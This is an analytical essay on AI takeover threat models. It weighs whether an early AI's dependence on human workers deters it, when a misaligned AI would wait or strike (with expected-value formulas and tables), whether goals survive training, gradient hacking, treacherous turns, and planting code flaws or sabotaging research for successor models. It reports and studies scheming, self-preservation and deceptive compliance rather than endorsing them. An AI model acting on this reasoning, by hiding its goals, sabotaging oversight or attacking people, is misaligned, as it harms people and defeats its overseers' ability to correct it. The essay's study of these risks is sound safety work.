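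This argument is convincing about secret practice, but companies want AIs to do these jobs and will pay for the practice. AI Impacts points out that asking an AI to prove it can rebuild itself would be obviously dangerous. A request to automate one inspection step in one chip factory doesn't look dangerous, but a few thousand such requests could together amount to the same test.

In the decision rule, dependence lowers the value of winning. Suppose that an AI which has killed everyone has a chance *k* of keeping itself going, and gets nothing if it can't. Its threshold is then 1/*k* times what it would otherwise be. For the three AIs that compared one unit of resources under restraint with a million after winning, the thresholds are:

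| Value of *w* units | AI needs nobody | *k* = 10% | *k* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| √*w* | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| *w*/(1 + *w*) | 50% | never attacks | never attacks |

An early AI system with no robots has practically no chance of surviving without people (*k* is close to zero), so even the linear AI in the top row holds back. But if *k* rises to one in a thousand, that AI will attack even when its chance of success is only one in a thousand. Dependence on people therefore deters a reckless AI only while that dependence is almost total.

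### Replacing people suddenly or gradually

According to apxhard, an AI could never know that it was ready to do without people. He imagines a subagent whose job is to map everything the AI consists of and protect it. The subagent maps the data centers, then the power and cooling water, then the factories that make fans and cables, then those factories' suppliers. Eventually it is modeling the people who guard a single cobalt mine in the Congo. The map is never finished, so any large change might cut off something vital. Apxhard concludes that humility is an instrumental goal for every AI, whatever its other goals, and that keeping people happy is part of being humble.

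A calculation supports him. Suppose an AI has found 1,000 things it depends on and is 99.9% sure it can replace each of them. If the risks are independent, the chance that all the replacements work is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, and that doesn't account for any dependencies the AI has missed. An AI that wanted to survive would be foolish to kill everyone at those odds.

But the same figures support replacing people step by step. An AI that changes one supplier at a time should expect about one failure in the 1,000 steps, and people will still be there to fix it. Apxhard says that large changes are much riskier than incremental ones, and one aim he gives his cautious AI is to prevent a human rebellion before robots have replaced the entire economy. He worries that replacement would take a long time and that people might break things before it was finished. Those are reasons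 for the AI to go slowly and keep people content in the meantime, but not reasons to stay dependent on them.

Staying dependent on people is also risky. The AI Apxhard describes has to worry that people will start a war that wrecks the semiconductor industry, and it can't model people any better than it can model its cobalt supply. An agent that mainly wanted to survive would probably want a backup source of power, chips and repair.

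People who automate power plants and chip factories for ordinary commercial reasons will gradually reduce an AI's dependence on human workers, whether or not the AI plans to replace them. A commenter under *The AI apocalypse myth* observed that Uber needed human drivers to make money but tried to develop driverless cars anyway, and that the drivers kept driving for Uber in the meantime.

Dependence might also restrain AIs that never think about it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) quotes Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. The paper tests this idea with a model of natural selection. In the model, some AI instances spend part of their resources on helping people, while others spend everything on copying themselves. Occasionally a failure hits many instances of the same AI at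 once, and people help to restore them. If the AIs can't restore themselves, they can't drive the human population to zero, because fewer AIs recover from failures as people become scarcer, and a smaller AI population does less harm.

The kindness Butler described is harder to produce. An AI that does nothing for people benefits from a thriving humanity just as much as one that helps, so selection favors helpfulness only if people restore helpful AIs in preference to others. Once AIs can do enough of their own repairs, selection no longer favors helpfulness, even if people identify the helpful ones perfectly. Selection can also increase AIs' capacity to repair themselves, even though no AI in the model plans to become independent.

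### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed using the concept of a self-sufficient AI population to describe the end of this dependence. Such a population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could copy itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. It would have to repair everything it ran on, mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and build new power plants. In the long run it would need to invent new technology when materials ran short, and perhaps protect itself from geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

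Her definition is stricter than it has to be for the self-preservation argument. A group of AIs that could maintain itself at a constant size for centuries would not count as self-sufficient, because it couldn't grow, but it could kill everyone and survive.

The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AIs can do. If AIs had every necessary skill but people still ran the power plants by hand, the AIs might not survive if everyone died. Cotra expects the gap between AIs having the skills and the work being automated to last no more than a couple of years, because companies throughout the AI industry will automate their own work as fast as they can.

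In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee argue about whether self-sufficient AI is realistic. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of it within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

#### Hands

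Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but most do little useful work. Lee blames the hardware, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra leans toward blaming the software, as she does for the slow progress of self-driving cars.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for her side. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks that have no sense of touch. If a person can do a job through a crude machine, the hardware is good enough for that job and an AI would only need to control it well. This doesn't show that crude machines can do every job, but Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands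 could do most of them, though he says people might have to redesign the world's equipment "to have bigger knobs or something".

#### Repair

Lee's better argument is that robots are less durable than people. He says a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. They worked well, so he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

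Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Lee gives the example of a bad robot whose elbow motor grinds down after a week, when it would have earned about $5,000. The profit from a robot therefore depends heavily on whether it lasts for weeks or years, and on what each repair costs.

An AI that wanted independence could tolerate much worse robots than a business could. Suppose a robot breaks down after every 168 hours of work and another robot needs 20 hours to repair it. Repairs then take up about 12% of the fleet's labor, which leaves plenty for running a power station. If each repair took 168 hours, repairs would take up all the fleet's labor. But the AI needs people to build the first fleet, and people won't build millions of robots that lose money unless they have some other reason to.

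#### Unwritten skills

Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things about particular machines that no textbook contains. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that AIs may become such good learners that they could start out doing the job badly and improve by trial and error.

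Lee doubts that the profits are so large, since a chip factory might not run much faster without its staff. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can supply, which gives companies a strong reason to automate the building and running of new factories. Her second answer, which matters more for an AI deciding whether to attack, is that an AI with a large store of chips and a way to keep the power on can take its time learning to make more.

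#### How many people an AI still needs

AIs may be able to get by with fewer people before they can do without them entirely. Cotra asks Lee about an AI population that depends on only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces so that the AIs can tell them what to do. Lee agrees that something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thinks it would take tens of millions of people because the jobs are so scattered. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the 1% of the work that robots can't.

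Cotra also guesses that AIs need tens of millions of people today. She would like researchers to estimate how many people could die without affecting the AIs, and to track how many the AIs still need over time. Once the AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to sustain a takeover.

Binder argues that leftover human tasks would hardly slow an automated economy. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That may be right about growth, but if an AI killed everyone, the twentieth task would stop, and so would everything that relied on it.

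#### Routes without robots

Cotra also takes seriously a path that doesn't need humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems in a data center might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could need a completely different kind of technology and take decades. He says airplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy efficient as a bird. The timing of this route is hard to predict, so it is a poor basis for an early AI's plans. An AI that killed its maintenance workers in the hope of such a breakthrough would be making the kind of untested bet that AI Impacts describes.

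#### Newer estimates

Cotra and Lee agree that the number, price and repairability of humanoid robots over the next few years would be good evidence about who is right. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They don't trust the trend, because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. If robots became extremely useful and demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gears for the joints.

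A robot that worked nonstop would do about four 40-hour working weeks every week, so replacing 20 million workers would take roughly 5 million robots. Factories could therefore build enough robots within a few years of the technology becoming good enough. Binder likewise expects annual production to reach tens of millions within a few years of AGI, though he says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. On these figures, most of a 50-year wait would have to be spent making robots capable and durable. Lee's examples are good reasons to doubt Cotra's ten years, but giving less than a 10% chance to the next twenty seems overconfident when AI itself is improving so quickly.

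In a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce that sector's output to zero. She calls the point at which this stops being true "adequacy". She expects AIs to reach it in AI research within a couple of years, if they haven't already, and to do better research without people than with them about three years after that. Mastering mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Her forecast depends on success in research carrying over to physical work, which Lee doubts. But they agree that killing everyone now would also destroy the AIs.

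### Ruling people without killing them

An AI that needs workers to supply its power has a reason to keep them alive, but it could still rule them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. For a takeover of this kind, *k* is close to 1, so the higher thresholds in the table don't apply.

AI Impacts considers whether an AI might enslave or persuade people with the skills it needs until it had learned those skills itself. It answers that the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who are scattered around the world, and that this is significantly harder than winning over a chosen few. But most of these people already keep AIs running for wages, and the AI would mainly need them to keep coming to work. Gaining control of governments and armies would be harder.

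The AI's dependence on workers would still give them some power. They could strike or sabotage the grid, which would be more dangerous to an AI ruler that stops existing in a blackout than to a human dictator. This danger belongs in premise 2, and it is greatest while the AI needs tens of millions of people in many countries. An AI that needed only a few thousand could pay them very well or keep them under guard.

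Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a team that looked for ways an AI could kill every human. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they found it would be very hard but not impossible. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To succeed, an AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control the physical systems that do the killing, get people's help and hide what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without people.

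The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, replies that conquerors seldom kill everybody. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any pace. The Rotterdam example makes conquest look too easy, because the German army had already invaded and an early AI system has no army. But the general point is sound. An AI could take over without meeting the first or last of Vermeer's four requirements, and dependence on people rules out only the last.

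*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes control of humanity's future long before people die out. Two AGI systems announce that they are the new government. A large minority of people accept them and fight a world war against the rest. The survivors live pleasant, entertaining lives under AI control and don't notice the AIs building a fleet of robots that can run the economy. When the AIs no longer need people, they start using them as raw material. The paper gives no probability for the scenario, but the scenario is consistent with everything AI Impacts says about dependence, since the AIs don't kill people they still need.

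*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple as saying that human extinction is 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only 1 to 5. He expects people to lose control through economic competition or through AIs' psychological hold on them, neither of which requires an AI that can survive without human labor. If he is right, most of the extra time that AIs' dependence on people gives humanity would come after people had lost the ability to use it.

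It is less clear what would happen once an AI no longer depended on people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes one route to extinction in which an AI with full control covers the planet with industry, and people die out unless it has some motive to keep them alive. A weak motive might be enough. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. The commenter still puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%.

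The suicide argument therefore gives an early AI system a strong reason not to kill everyone while it depends on them, but a much weaker reason not to take over. A commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth* pointed out that keeping people as slaves or livestock would also count as an existential catastrophe.

### An AI that does not mind ending itself

All of this assumes that the AI wants to survive, or has a goal that requires it to survive. AI Impacts justifies the assumption by pointing out that Yudkowsky's scenario is about AIs with long-term goals. An AI without such goals, like the systems with short, conditional goals discussed earlier, has little reason to take over.

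Some goals fall between these cases. Suppose an AI wants a certain number in a database never to change. With no people or electricity, nobody would ever change it, so the AI could permanently get what it wants by dying along with everyone else. In the terms of premise 1, the goal is as likely to succeed without the AI as with it. An AI might also want people dead, perhaps because its training left it with odd preferences about them. Redwood Research considers such preferences unlikely to be a large factor but doesn't dismiss them. AI Impacts notes that some people commit murder-suicide, and regards an AI that did the same as a problem worth considering, though a smaller one than an AI that kills to gain power.

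Dependence could still get in the way of such an AI, because it limits what the AI can do as well as what it has reason to do. Vermeer's fourth requirement applies whether or not the AI wants to live. To cause extinction after a plague or a nuclear war, the AI would have to hunt down isolated survivors, which it could not do if its power failed in the first weeks. It might kill billions of people without killing everyone. The exception among the methods Vermeer's team studied is releasing a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, which would stay in the atmosphere for centuries and keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped running. But to make that much gas, the AI would first have to keep a large chemical industry working and hide its purpose from the people who worked there.

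## Acting now or waiting

An AI that needs people to run its power stations is also vulnerable to them. Premise 4 is that an early AI system has a safer option than attempting a takeover, which is to keep working under human control. But developers routinely retrain and replace AI models, often for reasons unrelated to how a model behaves. An AI that holds back could be retrained or replaced at any time while it waits.

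*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that waiting to act could be a bad plan for an AI. It describes an AI that knows developers are training it, does whatever earns a high reward, and has a random final goal that means nothing to people. In the usual story, this AI hides its goal until it is sure to win. But in the meantime, more training might replace the goal with another meaningless one, which would be a catastrophe for the AI even though people wouldn't care. Developers might also apply a new alignment technique, or the company might drop the model because a better one has come out or the board has fired the chief executive.

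An AI that understood this might try to seize power before it was ready. The writer suspects that the "minimum viable takeover AI" could be worse than people at many tasks and far better at others, with bugs and weaknesses like those of today's language models. People would have a better chance of defeating such a system than one that had waited until it couldn't lose. But they would face the attempt sooner, whereas the self-preservation argument is that an early system won't make one.

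### How long a rational AI would wait

The post suggests that an AI would find the best time to act by weighing the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its chances improve. A simple model shows how this could work.

Let *p* be the AI's chance of success if it attacks today, and suppose the chance grows at a rate *g*. Suppose also that people remove the AI or alter its goals at a constant rate *h*, whatever it does. The AI values a successful takeover at 1, and it values both a failed attempt and removal at nothing. A plan to attack in *t* months is then worth

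*p* × e^(*gt*) × e^(−*ht*) = *p* × e^((*g* − *h*)*t*)

If *g* is larger than *h*, the plan gains value with every month of delay, so the AI waits. If *h* is larger, the plan loses value and the AI should attack at once. The starting chance *p* doesn't affect the choice, so when *h* is larger, an AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance would attack as promptly as one with even odds.

If the chance of success doubles every six months, *g* is about 11.6% a month. The AI then waits only if it is more likely than not to last six months unaltered. The table shows an AI that starts with a 5% chance of success. The last two columns give its chance of success at each date multiplied by its chance of lasting unaltered until then.

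| Months until the attempt | Chance of success by then | Value of the plan, *h* = 8% | Value of the plan, *h* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 10% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| 12 | 20% | 7.7% | 3.3% |
| 24 | 80% | 11.7% | 2.2% |

If the AI faces removal or alteration at a rate of 8% a month, it waits, although it has only a 38% chance of lasting a year. It would be certain to succeed after about 26 months, but there is a seven-in-eight chance that people would have removed or altered it by then. At a rate of 15% a month, it attacks immediately, despite a 95% chance of failure.

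Quicker turnover therefore has a mixed effect on people's safety. Raising *h* from 8% to 15% cuts the chance that this AI ever takes over from about 13% to 5%, but it makes the AI attempt a takeover today instead of in two years. The self-preservation argument is about immediate threats, so it holds only if *h* is low.

### The assumptions behind the result

Nobody knows *g* or *h* for a real system, and the model's answer is sensitive to more than these two numbers.

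The chance of success can't keep doubling, so suppose that its growth slows as it approaches 100%. Let the growth rate at any moment be *g* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is now the chance at that moment. The AI then attacks when this rate falls to *h*, which is when its chance of success reaches 1 − *h*/*g*. With *h* at 8% a month, it attacks at 31%, and even with *h* at 1%, it attacks at 91%. This AI therefore never waits for certainty, and the post's writer likewise expects the background risk of cancellation to limit how long an AI can wait for the last few percentage points.

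In the model, failure and removal are also equally bad for the AI. Its choice depends on the difference between them, so giving both the same small value would change nothing. But failure is probably worse, because a failed attempt could lead people to train the AI's goal out of every later model, whereas an ordinary replacement, trained with similar data and methods, might share much of the goal. If a replacement is worth 2% as much to the AI as a successful takeover, failure is worth nothing, and *h* is 15%, the AI waits until its chance of success is about 9%, instead of attacking at 5%. If a replacement is worth 20%, it waits until its chance is about 87%. The result therefore depends heavily on the value of a replacement, and an AI that expects its successors to resemble it has more reason to wait.

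Impatience has the opposite effect. An AI that values a takeover 4% less for each month of delay behaves as if *h* were four percentage points higher, so it would attack immediately even if *h* were 8%.

In the model, the AI has only two options. A commenter under the post objected that an AI no stronger than everyone else combined would first try trade or advocacy, and that its writings might keep winning support for its goals after developers deleted it. The post's writer found this sensible. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes making deals with early misaligned AIs to help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous ones.

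Another commenter doubted that a minimal takeover AI would be rational enough to follow any such rule, and thought some systems would probably break out too early and others would wait too long. A third commenter expected any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success to be quite rational. The second commenter agreed about general knowledge of the world, but replied that training might never have tested how well an AI reasons about its own future selves. This seems right, since few ordinary tasks require an AI to decide how much it cares about a retrained version of itself.

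### Whether goals survive training

The post's guess is that training is a bigger danger to the AI's goal than everything else that could end the project, including upheavals in the AI industry or civilization. If so, *h* depends mainly on whether an AI can keep its goal through training.

Some researchers think an AI's goals can survive further training. They argue that an AI that already seeks reward as a means to its own ends is trying as hard as it can to do what the training rewards, so more training should improve its skills without changing its goals. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls this the crystallization hypothesis. The report is about "schemers", AIs that perform well in training specifically to gain power later for themselves or for other AIs.

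The post responds that this "cuts both ways". If the goal makes no difference to performance, nothing in training pushes it to change, but nothing preserves it either. Carlsmith credits a similar point to Katja Grace. An AI that behaves well so that it can later make paperclips performs exactly as well as one that behaves well so that it can later make staples. Training could therefore turn the first AI into the second without any loss of reward, and the goal might "float around" among the many that motivate good behavior. Carlsmith guesses that a paperclip AI that knew this would happen wouldn't bother to play along.

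He also doubts that goals and skills are separate enough for training to change only the skills. In his example, a trillionaire offers an altruist billions of dollars to stack bricks in the desert for a million years. A machine connected to the altruist's brain reinforces whatever led to good stacking and weakens whatever led to bad stacking. The altruist plans to give the money away at the end, but by then may well love stacking bricks well and have no interest in charity.

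An AI might tolerate smaller changes to its goals. If training turned a paperclip AI into one that wanted only blue paperclips, the original AI would lose a little because some resources would go to paint, but it would still much prefer the blue-paperclip AI to anyone else. Yet a series of tolerable changes can add up to an intolerable one. The post points out that an AI halfway through a large change would see the remaining half as small and might no longer want to prevent it. An AI that waited for a better time to act could therefore lose the goal that made it wait before that time came.

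Goals that change easily don't necessarily make an attack more attractive. Carlsmith notes that someone already trapped in the brick-stacking desert might expect to lose most of their altruism and still stack bricks as well as possible, because a failed escape would lead to even more changes to their brain. The same difference between failure and removal made the AI wait in the model. An AI's choice also depends on whether it minds having its goals changed. One commenter on the post thinks AIs are extremely unlikely to have fixed goals, and so unlikely to rebel to protect them.

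An AI might also protect its goal deliberately. It could arrange its own thinking so that it would perform badly if its goal changed, which would steer training away from the change. Researchers call this gradient hacking, and Carlsmith thinks it would be hard for any AI that isn't wildly superhuman. According to the post, the timing of an attack depends on whether an AI learns to do this before it becomes strong enough to attempt a takeover. An AI that learned it first would not need to rush an attack before training changed its goal.

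### When waiting pays

A goal that survives training still has to get something out of the wait. Carlsmith lists several further conditions for this.

The goal must last until a model can act on it, which may take more than one generation of models. Suppose that a company trains a new model every year, and that only the third will be able to escape. The first model wants to build a peculiar data structure, behaves well, and keeps that goal through its own training. That doesn't make the third model want the same thing, unless the first can influence how developers train the second, and the second can do the same for the third, while people monitor both. But if similar training produces similar goals, the first model can simply help the third, for example by planting a flaw in code that the third can exploit later. The first model would then have a reason to behave well even if it expected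 developers to delete it next week.

The AI must also be patient enough. If it only wants gold coins over the next six months and can't escape for a year, it gains nothing by waiting. And it must expect a decent share of the gains. An AI at a second-tier company might foresee a general AI uprising in a few years, but expect to get little or nothing from it because so many AIs with different goals would take part.

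An AI has reason to wait only if it expects to gain more by waiting than it gives up. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might expect to make a dozen if it acted now, before developers caught and retrained it, or 10⁷⁰ if it behaved well and later took part in a successful takeover. It would wait even if it thought success was very unlikely. But an AI that mainly wanted to make *at least one* paperclip would make the dozen now. It might still want a galaxy's worth of machinery to check that the paperclip existed, but not enough to give up a sure paperclip. If its current task gave it no chance to make even one, waiting could be its best plan despite its modest goal.

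Carlsmith doesn't regard these conditions as a decisive objection to the idea that AIs will scheme, but each of them excludes some AIs. Many of the excluded AIs would go after what they wanted openly during training, where developers would correct them, rather than launch a desperate coup. The waiting model leaves out this small, visible disobedience, which would be a nuisance rather than an existential threat and may be a more common result of impatience than an attempt to take over the world.

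### People and rival AIs as threats

The AI researcher Nate Soares argues that self-preservation could give an AI a reason to attack people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a real danger to the first even if the people weren't. He thinks killing everyone before they build a rival would be easier for the AI than monitoring them all well enough to stop them.

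Soares is writing about an AI that could win. An early AI system has the same enemies, and people can also switch it off directly, but attacking them is far more dangerous for it. Suppose a well-behaved AI has a 10% chance of being shut down each year, while an attack has a 5% chance of making it permanently safe and otherwise ends in its deletion. An AI that wants to be running in ten years has a 35% chance if it behaves and a 5% chance if it attacks. Attacking gives better odds only if the AI is planning about 29 or more years ahead. Even then, it could behave well this year and attack later if its chances improved, which would usually be better than attacking now or obeying forever. The reply that an attack carries greater risk is therefore sound for an early system, but it supports postponing an attack rather than ruling one out.

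Rival AIs make waiting less attractive. If there is a 4% chance each month that another AI will take over first, *h* rises from 8% to 12%, and the AI in the waiting model attacks at once. Rivals can also slow the growth in the AI's chances of success, because people can use other AIs as guards. The AIs in Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs" attack for much the same reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a possible security dilemma in which people fear that the AI will gain power over them, and the AI anticipates that they might try to shut it down. As in Goldstein's two-round game, either side's fear can give the other a reason to strike first.

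A commenter on Soares's post thinks killing most people to win a conflict is most plausible for a weak AI, which may have no other way to make sure that people can't hurt it. It may also make threats and carry them out to force people to back down. A very powerful AI could guard people using almost none of its resources, and another commenter thinks it could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human being. But a weak AI also depends on people, so although it could kill a great many of them to intimidate the rest, it would have to leave some alive.

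### The treacherous turn

If an early AI decides to wait, people will see a system that behaves well. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, includes a story about how they might misread that behavior. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, and investigators blame the machines' poor judgment. Engineers build smarter machines, which have fewer accidents, and after years of such data people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group builds a general machine intelligence and tests it in a closed environment. It too behaves better as it gets smarter, so the group lets it out, and it turns on them.

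Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn," in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so more convincingly as it becomes more intelligent, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. If the self-preservation argument is right, a misaligned early system would behave the same way, because it would have no reason to hold back once acting was no longer dangerous to it.

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, describes a scenario with a company called Magma and a model called Alex. In the lab, Alex gets the most reward by always appearing safe while occasionally taking a chance to deceive its evaluators. Magma then releases many copies of Alex to do scientific research, and the copies change the world so fast that people lose track of what they are doing. Alex attempts a takeover when it expects to succeed. Cotra deliberately simplifies the scenario and assumes that Magma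 takes only the most basic precautions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests triggers that might lead an AI to turn against people, such as gaining control over critical infrastructure or recognizing that people have come to depend on it. The second trigger reverses the earlier situation, in which the AI was deterred because it depended on people.

An AI can also make a treacherous turn without caring about its own survival. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI expects that if its programmers terminate it, they will give its successor a similar goal. It therefore chooses to malfunction in an interesting and reassuring way. The programmers shut it down, believe they have learned something important about AI, and trust the next system more.

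In another example, an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy does not deceive anyone at first. For a long time, the best way to achieve its goal is to be helpful, charming and profitable. Then it becomes clever enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Tests for hidden hostility before that point would have found nothing, because the AI had no hostility to hide. *Can the AI afford to wait?* raises a related worry: an AI could become capable of taking over long before its situation leads it to consider doing so. By the time it considers a takeover, it might have no need to wait.

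### Good behavior as evidence

An AI's restraint is evidence about its goals only if an AI with bad goals would have behaved differently. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be any of 100 possible AIs. Fifty are aligned, 45 are misaligned but patient, and 5 are misaligned and reckless enough to take a risky action within a year. A year without such an action rules out the 5 reckless AIs, so the chance that the system is misaligned falls from 50% to 47%. Further years without one don't lower the chance if the patient AIs are still too weak to act. If 10 of the misaligned AIs had been patient and 40 reckless, the chance would have fallen from 50% to 17% after the first year.

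If the self-preservation argument is right, nearly all misaligned early systems would wait before acting on their goals. A system's good behavior would then be almost no evidence of what its goals are.

The waiting model suggests that a quiet year is better evidence of alignment if developers replace models quickly and new models have very different goals, because a misaligned AI with some chance of success then has a reason to act early. A misaligned AI that sees no chance of success, or expects its successors to share its goals, will probably stay quiet anyway.

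People would learn far more from a warning shot, meaning a failed or limited harmful act that alerts them to the danger, than from another year without one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an earlier report by Carlsmith, predicts some warning shots from weaker systems, because they are worse at anticipating what people will notice and correct. More capable systems anticipate this better, so warning shots should become rarer even if alignment hasn't improved. People might then conclude that they had solved the problem, or that the earlier systems had misbehaved only because they weren't clever enough.

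Developers' responses could make this worse. In the report's example, a system that developers penalize for lying may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Similarly, Cotra thinks the obvious response to a failed takeover attempt, giving Alex a large negative reward, would probably make it "more patient and calculating", so researchers would find further warning signs harder to see.

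## Whether a self-preserving AI would improve itself

An AI that is waiting for better odds could try to raise them by making itself more capable, as it does in many accounts of AI risk. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good speculated that a machine able to improve itself would get better at making further improvements, and so become far more capable than people. The usual reason to expect self-improvement, given in If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, is that being smarter probably helps with getting whatever one wants. If an early AI system improved itself quickly, premise 4 would soon no longer describe it.

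In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib replies that a more capable successor threatens the original AI much as a superhuman AI threatens people. He argues that an AI that could improve itself would have reason to fear the result, that it would probably understand this before it became able to improve itself, and that AIs that wanted to prevent such improvements could do so together.

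### Why an AI might fear its successor

Salib starts from the standard reasons for people to fear AI. A capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it reasons to gather resources and remove threats, and nobody knows how to ensure that it has the goals its maker intended. These reasons also apply when the maker is an AI. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel collector starts dismantling the hardware the paper clip AI runs on, and destroys the paper clip AI when it tries to intervene.

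The paper clip AI could instead train its successor with a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scores a system's behavior during training. But if the formula counts only the paper clips that each system makes for itself, the two will compete for metal. Giving both systems a single shared score would remove the competition, but their goals might still differ, because an AI can learn to value something that merely went along with a high score. For example, the original may have come to value bending metal, while its successor may find casting quicker and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would regard it as a failure because it wanted bent metal. To pass on its real goal, the original would have to find that goal among the billions of numbers in its weights.

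Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world, using one key for each chest. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was useful. In a new world with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The experiment shows that an AI can learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly, but not that two AIs trained in the same way learn different wrong goals. If both learned to hoard keys, the successor would pose little threat to the original.

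### Whether the AI would see the danger in time

This fear restrains an AI only if it sees the danger before it can improve itself, and only until it learns to align its successor, meaning to give the successor its own goals. Salib works through the six orders in which an AI could gain these abilities:

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see danger, align | Improves itself, then pauses when it sees the danger | Moderate |
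| Improve, align, see danger | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| See danger, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor | Low |
| See danger, align, improve | Holds back until it has all three abilities | Low |
| Align, see danger, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see danger | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely. To see the danger, an AI must know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must also have expert knowledge of machine learning. Aligning the result is harder still, since most ways of building a more capable AI don't produce an aligned one. People's abilities fit this pattern, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4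 also fit it when he first posted the paper in May 2023, because it could explain the danger but was not very good at machine learning research.

On this basis he predicts that AI progress will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way", and that people will then have a real chance of solving alignment first. He is less worried about the cases in the last two rows than their ratings suggest. Those cases are likely only if aligning an AI is easier than improving one. If it is, people, who can already improve AI, would soon be able to align it too. On the Lawfare podcast, he concluded only that the danger from self-improvement is "somewhat lower" than in the standard story.

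Salib's evidence about people also counts against him, because many people who understand the danger keep improving AI. He blames competition, and argues that AIs could escape it more easily. They might be able to show each other their code or predict what their exact copies will do, and at first there would be very few of them. He adds that the situation may be a stag hunt, a game in which all the players do best if they hold back together but each does badly by holding back alone. Stag hunts are somewhat easier to solve than ordinary arms races.

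These AIs would also have to stop people from building better systems. Salib suggests that they could corrupt research data, add bugs to code or damage hardware. But sabotage would be dangerous for an early AI system, since developers who discovered it could delete the system. If premise 3 is true, an AI cautious enough to avoid a takeover attempt should also be wary of sabotage. It is therefore hard to claim both that AIs could stop improvement and that early AIs would avoid risky actions.

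### Which improvements put the original's goals at risk

An AI has several ways of becoming more capable, and they threaten its goals to different degrees:

| Improvement | Effect on the original's goals | Risk to them |
|---|---|---|
| More or faster hardware | The weights stay the same, though great speed might change the AI's priorities | Low |
| Better tools | The weights stay the same | Low |
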